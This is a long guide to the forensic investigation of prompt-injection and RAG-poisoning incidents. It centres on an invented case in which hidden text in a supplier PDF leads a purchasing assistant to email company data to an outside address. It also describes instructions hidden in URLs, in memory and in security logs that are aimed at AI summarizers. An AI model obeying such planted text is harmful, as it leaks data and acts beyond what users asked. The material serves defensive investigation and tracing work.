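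If someone has already found a harmful email or record, starting there is quicker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario similar to the purchasing assistant example. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. An investigator who scanned those logs for odd entries might find none.

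### An invented case: from the email back to the PDF

In this invented case, the purchasing assistant is allowed to email any address without approval. On March 3, 2026, someone uses the portal account of the supplier Tarrow Fasteners to upload a quotation as a PDF with hidden text. On March 17, the assistant emails a price list to an outside address. Two days later, Dana finds the message in her Sent folder, doesn't recognize it and reports it.

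The security team sets the hold, pauses the mail tool and copies the assistant's configuration. It then looks up the message in the mail server's log:

```
2026-03-17 10:26:41 message-id=<c40e@manufacturer.example> sender=dana rcpt=quotes@tarrow-desk.example bytes=218400 status=delivered
```

This line establishes the act without relying on anything the orchestrator recorded. One message reached one recipient, and its size suggests an attachment. Four queries, written here in plain pseudocode, lead back from it:

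```
# 1. Which tool call sent this message?
FROM tool_events
WHERE target_id = "<c40e@manufacturer.example>"
SHOW trace_id, call_id, executed, credential

# 2. Which model output requested that call?
FROM model_events
WHERE trace_id = "a318" AND output.id = "call-57"
SHOW model_call, returned_model, output

# 3. What had the model read by then?
FROM prompt_events
WHERE trace_id = "a318" AND model_call <= 2
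SHOW parts in order, with origin, trust and stored text

# 4. Where did the suspicious part come from?
FROM index_events
WHERE document = "doc-6120"
SHOW action, doc_version, time, author, hidden_characters, chunks
```

Query 1 returns trace `a318`, Dana's token and the attachment, which was version 7 of the second-quarter price list. Query 2 shows that the second model call requested the email, although Dana had only asked the assistant to compare bolt prices. Query 3 returns chunk `doc-6120#1`, which contains a request to send the current price list to the address in the mail log. No other part of the prompt contains that address.

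Query 4 returns two versions of the PDF. The account `tarrow-sales2` uploaded the first, which contained 388 hidden characters, on March 3 and replaced it with a clean one on March 18. The team now copies both versions and their index entries. The match between the chunk and the recipient is strong evidence that the chunk caused the email, but proving it takes further tests.

In other cases the stored prompt may be the only record of the planted text. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker hides instructions in a web address, after the # sign. A browser doesn't send that part to the website, so the site's log can't contain it, but the summarizing tool copies the whole address into the prompt.

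### Searching forward for everyone else

Dana's report covers one email. The next queries look for everything else the planted text did:

```
# 5. Which chunks contain the hidden passage?
planted = chunks of doc-6120, version 1,
          WHERE text contains the passage                    -> 1 chunk

# 6. How far did it get?
retrieved = traces WHERE results contain planted             -> 41
in_prompt = retrieved WHERE planted has in_prompt = true     -> 12
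mailed    = in_prompt WHERE send_mail succeeded after
            a model call that read planted                   -> 3

# 7. Where else does the outside address appear?
mail_log         WHERE rcpt ends with "tarrow-desk.example"        -> 2
supplier_changes WHERE new_value contains "tarrow-desk.example"    -> 1
```

Query 5 matters because chunks overlap. The passage lies within the first 400 tokens, so only one chunk contains it. If it were in the middle of the document, two chunks would contain it, and a search for one chunk's ID would miss the requests that used the other chunk.

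Query 7 searches by address, so it could also find a message with no trace, which would point to a stolen token. It finds two messages, both among the three from query 6. The third email went to Tarrow's real address because a buyer, Lena, had asked for it, so simply counting the emails would have given three leaks instead of two.

The investigator also had to search for requests that read the changed supplier record. In one of the nine requests that sent no mail, the assistant wrote the outside address into the notes field of Tarrow's record. Four later requests outside the 41 read that field. None of them sent mail, but the investigator could establish this only by reading their traces too, which brought the total to 16 traces, or two hours and 40 minutes at ten minutes each.

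The team also checks every other document from `tarrow-sales2` and searches the whole index for the same passage. It finds two more PDFs from the account, neither with hidden text.

| Time in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 09:42 | The indexing job adds version 1 of Tarrow's PDF | Indexing event |
| March 11, 14:31 | The assistant mails Tarrow's real address, as Lena asked | Tool event, mail log |
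| March 13, 11:08 | During a request from Omar, the assistant writes the outside address into Tarrow's record | Record history |
| March 17, 10:26 | The assistant mails the price list to the outside address during Dana's request | Tool event, mail log |
| March 18, 15:47 | The assistant mails a contract summary to the same address during Ravi's request | Tool event, mail log |
| March 18, 17:30 | The job adds the clean version 2 but leaves the chunks of version 1 searchable | Indexing event |
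| March 19, 08:50 | Dana reports the message | Help desk ticket |
| March 19, 08:56 | The team sets the hold and pauses the mail tool | Configuration log |
| March 19, 09:40 | The team confirms both leaks and their attachments | Investigation notes |

Nobody had noticed the second leak.

A company investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot can't reconstruct an incident in this much detail from activity metadata alone. Microsoft's sample query can list who used Copilot and when, but it couldn't separate the 12 requests from the 41.

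### Who and what counts as exposed

| Group | Requests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted chunk in the search results only | 29 | No exposure through this document |
| In the prompt, no email | 9 | Check every answer and record change; repair one record |
| In the prompt, email to Tarrow's real address | 1 | Compare the message with Lena's request |
| In the prompt, email to the outside address | 2 | Treat everything in both messages as exposed |

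Three items left the company: the price list, a summary of Northmoor's contract, and two sentences from a staff email that the assistant quoted in its March 18 message. The price list gives the name and phone number of a sales contact at each of 14 suppliers. Those 14 people count as exposed, as do the two people who signed the contract and the author of the quoted email. Dana and Ravi also count as exposed, because their names and addresses appear as senders.

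Both prompts contained other chunks, but the stored messages show that their text wasn't sent out. Without those messages, the team would have to treat every chunk in both prompts as exposed.

### The same case with one record missing

Suppose the company had failed to keep one kind of record. Each gap removes a different conclusion:

| Missing record | What the investigator still finds | Conclusion lost |
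|---|---|---|
| Chunk list | The prompt's text, including the hidden passage, but not its source | That the passage came from Tarrow's PDF, and how many requests retrieved it |
| Document version | A document ID that leads to the clean PDF | That the PDF held the passage when Dana's request used it |
| Tool arguments | The recipient, the time and a size of 218,400 bytes | Which file left the company |
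| Credential | An email with Dana as its sender | Whose permissions the call used, and what else it could have reached |

Other records can fill some gaps in the logs. If the chunk list is missing but the company stored the prompts, a text search for the passage finds the 12 requests that contained it, but not the 29 in which the chunk was retrieved but left out of the prompt. If the prompts are missing too, any of the roughly 800,000 requests between March 3 and March 19 could have received the passage.

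The old chunks are still in the index only because the job failed to remove them. Even with those chunks, the team could not tell which version of the document Dana's request had used.

A copy in the Sent folder can replace the tool arguments if nobody has deleted it. Otherwise the company would have to treat every file Dana could attach, possibly thousands, as exposed.

The missing credential record matters most when an application can use either a narrowly scoped token or a shared account, because the mail server may list Dana as the sender in both cases. If the team can't rule out the shared account, it has to replace that account's credentials and check every mailbox the account can access.

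### Choosing what to switch off

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves | Save beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the mail tool | All email through the assistant, including wanted email | False answers, record changes, and mail sent with a stolen token | The current setting |
| Block the document, then delete it from the index | New retrievals | Copies in records, memories and open conversations | The file, its chunks and its permissions |
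| Restore a changed record or memory | Later requests that would read the planted value | The original document | Old and new values, with trace IDs |
| Revoke tokens | Anyone using a stolen token | Planted text, which works again with the next token | Token IDs and their recent use |
| Roll back the system prompt | Behavior that a prompt change introduced | Attacks that also worked under the old prompt | Both versions |

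Nearly all the benefit in the Tarrow case comes from the first three actions. The team blocks both versions of the PDF, restores the notes field and ends the 12 conversations whose history may contain the passage, since a later turn could repeat it. Revoking Dana's token would achieve nothing because it expired ten minutes after the orchestrator received it. The system prompt hasn't changed since February, so rolling it back wouldn't help either.

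Buyers need email to do their jobs, so the mail tool can't stay off for long. The Isle of Man centre suggests read-only tools or human approval for high-impact actions. The purchasing assistant could return with a person approving every new recipient on a screen that shows the full address and all attachments.

The company can also quickly block the one outside address, but the attacker can register another. Microsoft accepts blocklists as a first measure but calls them "a losing proposition" as a permanent one. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, widen the search over the next 24 hours, and then repair the source, which may take longer. For this company, repairing the source means flagging hidden text during indexing and making sure that a new version of a document replaces the old one.

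Much of OWASP's eradication list concerns model weights and training data. A company that rents its model through an API doesn't control these, and a planted PDF doesn't change them.

Checking the repair depends on its type. One query can confirm that the index no longer holds the chunk. If the company has changed a prompt or a filter instead, a single clean test proves little, because the model's output varies. The passage had a visible effect in three of 12 requests. If each test independently had the same 25% chance of failure, an unrepaired assistant would pass $n$ tests in a row with probability

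$$P(n)=0.75^{\,n}$$

This is 75% for one test and about 4% for 11 tests. The tests should therefore use a range of realistic questions, and the team should keep an alert on the passage and the outside domain for some weeks afterwards.

### When a model reads the logs

Reading traces is slow, and CoSAI suggests using AI to summarize evidence. It also warns that attackers can target these tools and recommends running them in an isolated environment.

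The summary is the riskiest part of that suggestion. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested planted instructions in security logs on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, with 200 logs per condition. Summarizing was substantially more vulnerable than classifying entries or recommending a response. An attacker may not need a document to get text into a log. Applications typically log the user's input when it causes an error (*LogJack*, 2026), so a deliberately faulty request can put the attacker's text there.

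A model that summarized the 12 Tarrow traces would read the hidden passage 12 times. Cutting off the model's mail and network access prevents another leak, but the passage could still lead the model to describe Ravi's email as routine or leave it out of the summary.

Ordinary database queries should therefore decide which requests belong to the case. A model can then sort those requests into fixed categories, and a program can check that the model returned all 12. A person should read the trace of every request that sent mail or changed a record, whatever category the model chose.

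### The first report

If the company became aware of the breach at 09:40 on Thursday, March 19, when it confirmed the attachments, its 72 hours end on Sunday morning. The first report should separate three kinds of statement:

- **Confirmed:** the assistant sent two messages to an outside address, with the files, people and times listed above.
- **Probable:** the hidden passage in Tarrow's PDF led to both messages.
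- **Open:** who controlled `tarrow-sales2`. A Tarrow employee or someone with a stolen login could have uploaded the PDF.

The later review should look for more than one cause. Microsoft notes that an AI incident can have several contributing factors, and that a process that waits for certainty will stall. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes across the whole system. In this incident, the parser accepted hidden text, the mail tool accepted any address, and nobody reviewed the assistant's outgoing mail. CoSAI advises holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident and removing personal data before sharing the findings outside the company.

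### A drill before any incident

CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, and the Isle of Man centre suggests scenarios such as prompt injection and a compromised connector. These show whether people know their roles, but participants can agree to "check the chunk list" without finding out that nobody records one. CoSAI also recommends technical drills, which can test the logs themselves:

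1. One employee, the planter, uploads a harmless PDF that only test accounts can open. It contains an invented phrase and a hidden request to mail that phrase to a mailbox the company owns.
2. The planter asks questions that retrieve the PDF, including some where it should rank too low to enter the prompt. One request asks openly for an ordinary email.
3. The planter writes down what happened in each request, seals the list and replaces the PDF with a clean version.
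4. A week later, an investigator who knows nothing about the PDF receives one line from the mail server's log.
5. The investigator answers the questions below from logs and stored text alone, and the team compares the answers with the sealed list.

The model may ignore the hidden request in the PDF. If it does, the planter asks for the email directly, and the investigator should conclude that a user requested it. An investigator who blames the PDF anyway can learn from that mistake before a real case.

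| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What left, when, and to whom? | Mail log, executed tool arguments |
| Whose request was it, and whose permissions did it use? | Trace, user, credential |
| Which text asked for the email, if any? | Prompt parts with stored text |
| Which version of which document held it, and who uploaded it? | Chunk list, document version, indexing event |
| Which other requests received the text? | `in_prompt` marks |
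| Which of these answers remain uncertain? | All of the above |

A correct answer earns two points if it cites a specific record and one point if it doesn't. Answering "The logs can't show this" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses one point to discourage guessing. The team should also record how long each answer took.

The list of other requests needs a finer score. If $T$ is the set of requests that really received the text and $F$ is the set the investigator reports, then

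$$\text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap T|}{|T|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap T|}{|F|}$$

In the Tarrow case, reporting all 41 retrievals would give 100% recall and 29% precision. Reporting only the three requests that sent mail would give 100% precision but only 25% recall, and would miss the altered supplier record. The company should insist on full recall, even though low precision adds reading time, because low recall can leave a leak undiscovered.

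If nobody could answer a question during the drill, the logs are usually missing a specific field, which the builder can add before repeating the drill. The company should also repeat the drill after each major update of the orchestrator or its tracing library.

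## Tracing a bad answer or action to its source

The first report on the Tarrow leak concluded only that the hidden passage had probably led to the emails. The passage was in the prompt, and no other part of it contained the outside address, but text in a prompt may not affect the model's output. An investigator can reach three findings about a text, and each needs its own evidence.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
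|---|---|---|
| Presence: the text was in the prompt | The stored prompt for that model call | Whether the model used it |
| Citation: the model named the text as its source | The answer, and a record of which text each citation label stood for | Whether the model relied on that text or on another |
| Cause: the text changed the result | Repeated runs with and without the text | Whether anyone planted it |

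Suppose the assistant has both a recent message and an old contract that give Northmoor's delivery date. Even if it cites the message, it may have copied the date from the contract. Wang and colleagues also point out that a false memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it.

### Why a citation needs a table of labels

Assistants often number the texts in a prompt and cite them by number. The number 3 may refer to Northmoor's message in one request and to a gasket catalogue in the next, so a log that records only "source: 3" doesn't identify the source.

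Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when a model reconstructs an incident without the table that links labels to records. They used saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had to list the labels of the inputs it was relying on. In one case, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and gave its basis as `in-3`. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the records and answered three questions:

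1. Did the account number appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier records contained it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The bill's text answers the second question. Answering the third requires the table row that identifies `in-3` as the bill. Without that row, the correct answer to the third question is that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. One score compared it with the complete record, including anything they had withheld from the reader. The other checked whether the evidence the reader had seen justified the answer. A correct guess passes the first check and fails the second. Of the 64 saved runs, 28 needed the table for the third question:

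| Reader | Table | Supported findings | Justified "can't tell" | Unsupported claims | Correct guesses among those claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in ways that didn't involve an unsupported claim.

Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 runs, but it still guessed at the citations. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of this guessing. With the table, the number of its answers that agreed with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49, while the number justified by its evidence rose from 26 to 49.

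For questions like these, a database query is a better tool than a model. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 cases right with the table, and without it identified each case it couldn't settle. Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem, because without the table both readers made the same correct but unsupported guess in 11 cases.

The study is small, with 64 runs from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Each reader answered once per condition, and no human investigators took part. The researchers removed the table themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one. Still, the fix takes little work. If the purchasing assistant numbers its sources, the orchestrator can add each number to the matching entry in the prompt record's `parts` list.

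### Removing one chunk at a time

Testing for a cause requires a replay, which means running a recorded step again, often with one input removed. An investigator can do this by hand:

1. Take the stored prompt of the model call that went wrong, with its settings and tool definitions.
2. Send it again unchanged, to check that the bad result recurs.
3. Replace one chunk with neutral text of the same length and send the prompt again.
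4. Restore that chunk and repeat the test with the next one.

The replay must not run any tool calls the model outputs, or the test could mail the price list again. The investigator should also reuse the stored prompt instead of deleting the document and asking the question again. A new search would replace the missing chunk with another, which could change the answer. Cui and Liu list this among the main difficulties of tracing poisoned text.

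Take the false gasket approval, with a prompt cut down to three chunks. The assistant answered "H7" when the approved gasket is the G3.

| Chunk removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | H7 |
| Halden's data sheet | G3 |
| Engineering's message approving the G3 | H7 |
| Page from a gasket catalogue | H7 |

The answer changes only when we remove the data sheet, so the data sheet caused it. Suppose Halden had also sent an email with the same false approval, and that email replaced the catalogue page.

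| Chunks removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | H7 |
| Halden's data sheet | H7 |
| Halden's email | H7 |
| Engineering's message | H7 |
| Data sheet and email | G3 |

Either planted chunk is enough to make the model answer "H7", so removing just one doesn't change the answer. An investigator who only tried single removals would wrongly conclude that neither chunk was responsible. Giving the model each chunk alone would identify both, because it would answer "H7" each time.

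Testing chunks alone, by contrast, can miss texts that cause a false answer only in combination. One planted text might say that the H7 replaces the G3 from revision 5 of the standard, and another that revision 5 is now in force. Neither produces the false answer alone, but removing either one restores the right answer. An investigator therefore needs to test each chunk alone and also to test the answer with each chunk removed.

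Six chunks can be kept or removed in $2^6=64$ combinations. Running each combination 20 times takes 1,280 model calls and about 9.9 million tokens, less than 1% of the tokens the purchasing assistant processes in a day. That is practical for a serious leak, although removing each chunk alone and each of the 15 pairs will usually be enough to start with.

### Random output and retired models

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one replay proves little. Suppose an investigator replays Dana's request from the Tarrow case 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the hidden passage masked. The model tries to email the outside address in five of the unchanged runs and in none of the masked ones. If the passage made no difference, the chance that all five attempts would fall among the unchanged runs is

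$$\frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}}\approx 2.4\%$$

That is good evidence that the passage caused the attempts. If there had been only ten runs of each kind, with three attempts against none, the chance would have been 10.5%, too high to rule out luck.

If the bad result never recurs in the unchanged runs, the test is inconclusive. In an earlier experiment, Yun and colleagues replayed their one suitable case twice with the suspicious text and twice without it. The incident didn't recur in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether the text had mattered. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed reduces variation between runs, but they note that this doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model.

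The model may also no longer be available, as PaLM 2 was not when researchers repeated the PoisonedRAG attack. A replay on a successor model shows only how that model responds to the passage. If the successor also emails the outside address, the passage can cause such an action, but if it doesn't, the older model may still have followed the passage.

The investigator should run the replays as soon as the prompts are secured, while the provider still offers the same model version. A company that runs an open-weight model can archive the weights and the serving software with the evidence. With a hosted model, a fixed version identifier helps, but the provider may have changed its filters since the incident.

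### RAGForensics: asking a model about each text

A replay tests only the chunks in one prompt. Other planted texts may have ranked just too low to enter it and could appear in the next. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) present RAGForensics, a tool that searches the document store for them. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

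1. Retrieve the $K$ texts most similar to the question.
2. For each text, ask a language model whether the text tries to induce the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true.
3. Set aside every text that gets a "yes" and search again without them.
4. Stop when the model has judged $K$ texts harmless.

For the gasket question, the model would label both the data sheet and the email "yes" in the first round. Removing them would make retrieval return two new texts, which the model would label next.

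RAGForensics relies on planted texts visibly supporting the wrong answer. Some attacks instead make the assistant refuse to answer, using instructions that can also mislead the judging model. In later tests on two question sets, largely the same team found that RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks. Even after the team removed every text RAGForensics had flagged, one of these attacks still succeeded at least 69% of the time on each of five question sets.

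A "yes" also doesn't prove that a text caused the answer, because, as Cui and Liu point out, a text can support an answer without being responsible for it. An old engineering note that once approved the H7 would also get a "yes", even if the model had ignored it.

### RAGOrigin: three scores for each text

RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who Taught the Lie?*, relies less on one model's judgment. It first sets how many search results to examine. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of $K$ and has the assistant's model answer from each group alone. It stops when half the groups tested don't produce the wrong answer. With $K=5$, if groups 1 and 2 produce the wrong answer "H7" and groups 3 and 4 don't, it stops after group 4 and examines those 20 texts.

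Each text $u$ then gets three scores:

- **Similarity**, $\mathrm{ES}(u)$: how close the text's embedding is to that of the question.
- **Semantic relation**, $\mathrm{SC}(u)$: how well a language model can predict the question after reading the text.
- **Influence**, $\mathrm{GC}(u)$: how well that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

For a question $q$ and a wrong answer made up of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the influence score is the average log probability

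$$\mathrm{GC}(u)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P\bigl(r_j\mid u,\,q,\,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1}\bigr)$$

The semantic score has the same form, with the question's tokens in place of the answer's. RAGOrigin converts each score to a common scale, on which 0 is the average of the texts under examination and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u)+\overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

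Suppose Halden's data sheet scores 1.4, 1.1 and 1.6, for a mean of 1.37. Engineering's message is just as relevant but points to the G3, so it might score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, for a mean of 0.37. A clustering algorithm then splits the texts into two groups by mean score and labels the higher group as poisoned.

Combining the scores helps when one of them fails. In another test, which used pairs of planted texts that work only together, like the two about revision 5, RAGOrigin classified 96% to 100% of texts correctly, depending on the question set.

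The scoring method needs the model's token probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. A small open model can substitute for the one that gave the wrong answer, and even one with half a billion parameters worked nearly as well in the tests. This could help when the original model has been retired, although the scores then describe the substitute's behavior.

The clustering always produces two groups, so the tool can label texts as poisoned when nobody planted anything. As a check, the team asks the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model. This check identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. It wouldn't identify an honest mistake in a stored document, because the model makes that error only when it reads the document.

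RAGOrigin also depends on honest reports. Someone with a buyer's login could report a correct answer as wrong to get a competitor's genuine document removed. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person confirm each case. Their method covers only single questions, so it doesn't account for earlier turns of a conversation.

### RAGCharacter: masking smaller and smaller passages

The first two tools flag whole texts. If a supplier's 4,000-token contract contains one false sentence, deleting the contract also removes the correct terms. RAGCharacter, the replay method behind the prompt offsets that Cui and Liu recommend logging, looks for the passage itself:

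1. Find the highest-ranked chunk that contains the wrong answer, mask only those words, and replay the prompt. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise mask whole chunks, one at a time and at most five, to find the one with the strongest effect.
3. Within that chunk, mask up to five sentences and then, if necessary, up to 12 shorter passages.
4. Cut the best passage in half repeatedly, keeping a half whose removal still suppresses the answer.
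5. If the wrong answer survives, leave the mask in place and start another round, up to three in all.

The last step helps with duplicates. If the data sheet and the email are each enough on their own, the first round can mask one and the second round the other. With four such texts, three rounds would leave one unmasked, unless the company raised the limit.

The tool reports two passages. The attribution passage supports the wrong answer and goes in the forensic report. The causal passage is the shortest one the search finds whose removal suppresses the answer. The two can differ because masking a few words of a false sentence may be enough to suppress the answer.

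### How well the three methods performed

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin, main tests | RAGCharacter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Attacks | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Cases | 50 wrong answers per attack and question set | 100 wrong answers per attack and question set | Wrong answers from six models that matched planted text |
| Planted material missed | At most 3.2% of texts | Under 1% of texts | No separate figure |
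| Harmless material flagged | At most 2.7% of harmless texts | At most 3% of harmless texts | 0% to 23% of the characters marked |

The columns aren't directly comparable. RAGCharacter's errors concern the edges of a passage, and its main measure is overlap. If $M$ is the set of characters it marks and $T$ the set that the attacker planted, then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap T|}{|M\cup T|}$$

If it marks 90 characters, 80 of them from a 100-character planted passage, the overlap is $80/110\approx 73\%$ and 11% of the marked characters are harmless. Across the attacks, the average overlap ranged from 84% to 97% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 94% on MS-MARCO, where the search results contained more competing texts.

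These figures apply to the attribution passage, which the tool chooses largely by matching the words of the wrong answer, and don't measure how accurately the replay finds the causal passage. The method works best when the planted text states the answer outright, in one or a few continuous passages.

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. The newest model in the RAGCharacter study, GPT-5 mini, declined to answer in 88% to 97% of cases, which left few wrong answers to trace. The tests cover only question answering, not tool calls. For the Tarrow leak, an investigator could apply these tracing methods to the outside address instead of a wrong answer, but would first have to test this on known cases.

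The methods work best together because RAGOrigin can search the store for suspicious texts and replays can test the ones that were in the prompt. A text that never entered the prompt can't have caused this result, so investigators should label it "similar to the planted text".

### Origin: from the incident to the function call

Many applications don't record where each part of a prompt came from. Their logs may show only that the agent searched its knowledge base, while the source code has hundreds of places where outside content could enter. Origin, a tool by Cai and colleagues, looks for the function call that first brought the bad content in.

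The main example is GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that writes research reports. A user received a report with false information about one topic. Using the ordinary log, the analyst could rule out that the model had invented the answer or that webpages had been manipulated, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned knowledge base. The log didn't show which function had read the poisoned file.

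An analysis of the source code found 1,895 function calls that could bring in outside content. Using the log to exclude code that hadn't run still left 1,518. The relevant call was `loader.load()`, whose name doesn't suggest a knowledge base. To recognize it, the analyst had to find where the program defined `loader`, look at the classes behind it and work out what the surrounding function was for. Doing this for all 1,518 calls would take hours.

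Origin narrows the search in three steps:

1. It follows the data from every such call through the program's variables and functions.
2. It sorts the functions by their role, such as receiving user input, using memory or documents, or assembling prompts. The developers first label which functions read or write outside and inside sources.
3. The analyst asks whether data can flow from one role to another, for example from stored documents to the prompt. A second query then follows the path between particular variables.

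The tests covered eight incidents in five open-source applications, involving hidden instructions, poisoned documents and poisoned memory. In every incident, the analyst narrowed the candidates to the correct one. Origin reduced the code to inspect by 64% to 94% compared with the full map of data flows.

An incident in the assistant Quivr resembles the change to Northmoor's contact address. An attacker's chat message entered the assistant's memory in one session and later affected an answer given to another user. The analyst traced the two sessions separately and connected them because one wrote to the table `chat_history` and the other read from it.

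Origin traces the problem to a function call, so the analyst still has to identify the document involved. If the application logged the call's arguments, the analyst can use them to name the poisoned file. Otherwise, Origin shows the developers where to add a log entry for next time. Labeling the functions also takes work. In GPT-Researcher, 353 of 607 functions need examination, although a language model can draft the labels for a developer to review.

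Origin is designed for fixed workflows, in which the source code determines each step. It does not cover agents such as OpenClaw, where the model determines the next step at run time. The purchasing assistant combines the two designs, because its code always runs the search but the model determines the tool calls. Origin therefore suits the search better than the tool loop, where the investigator still needs the record of each call.
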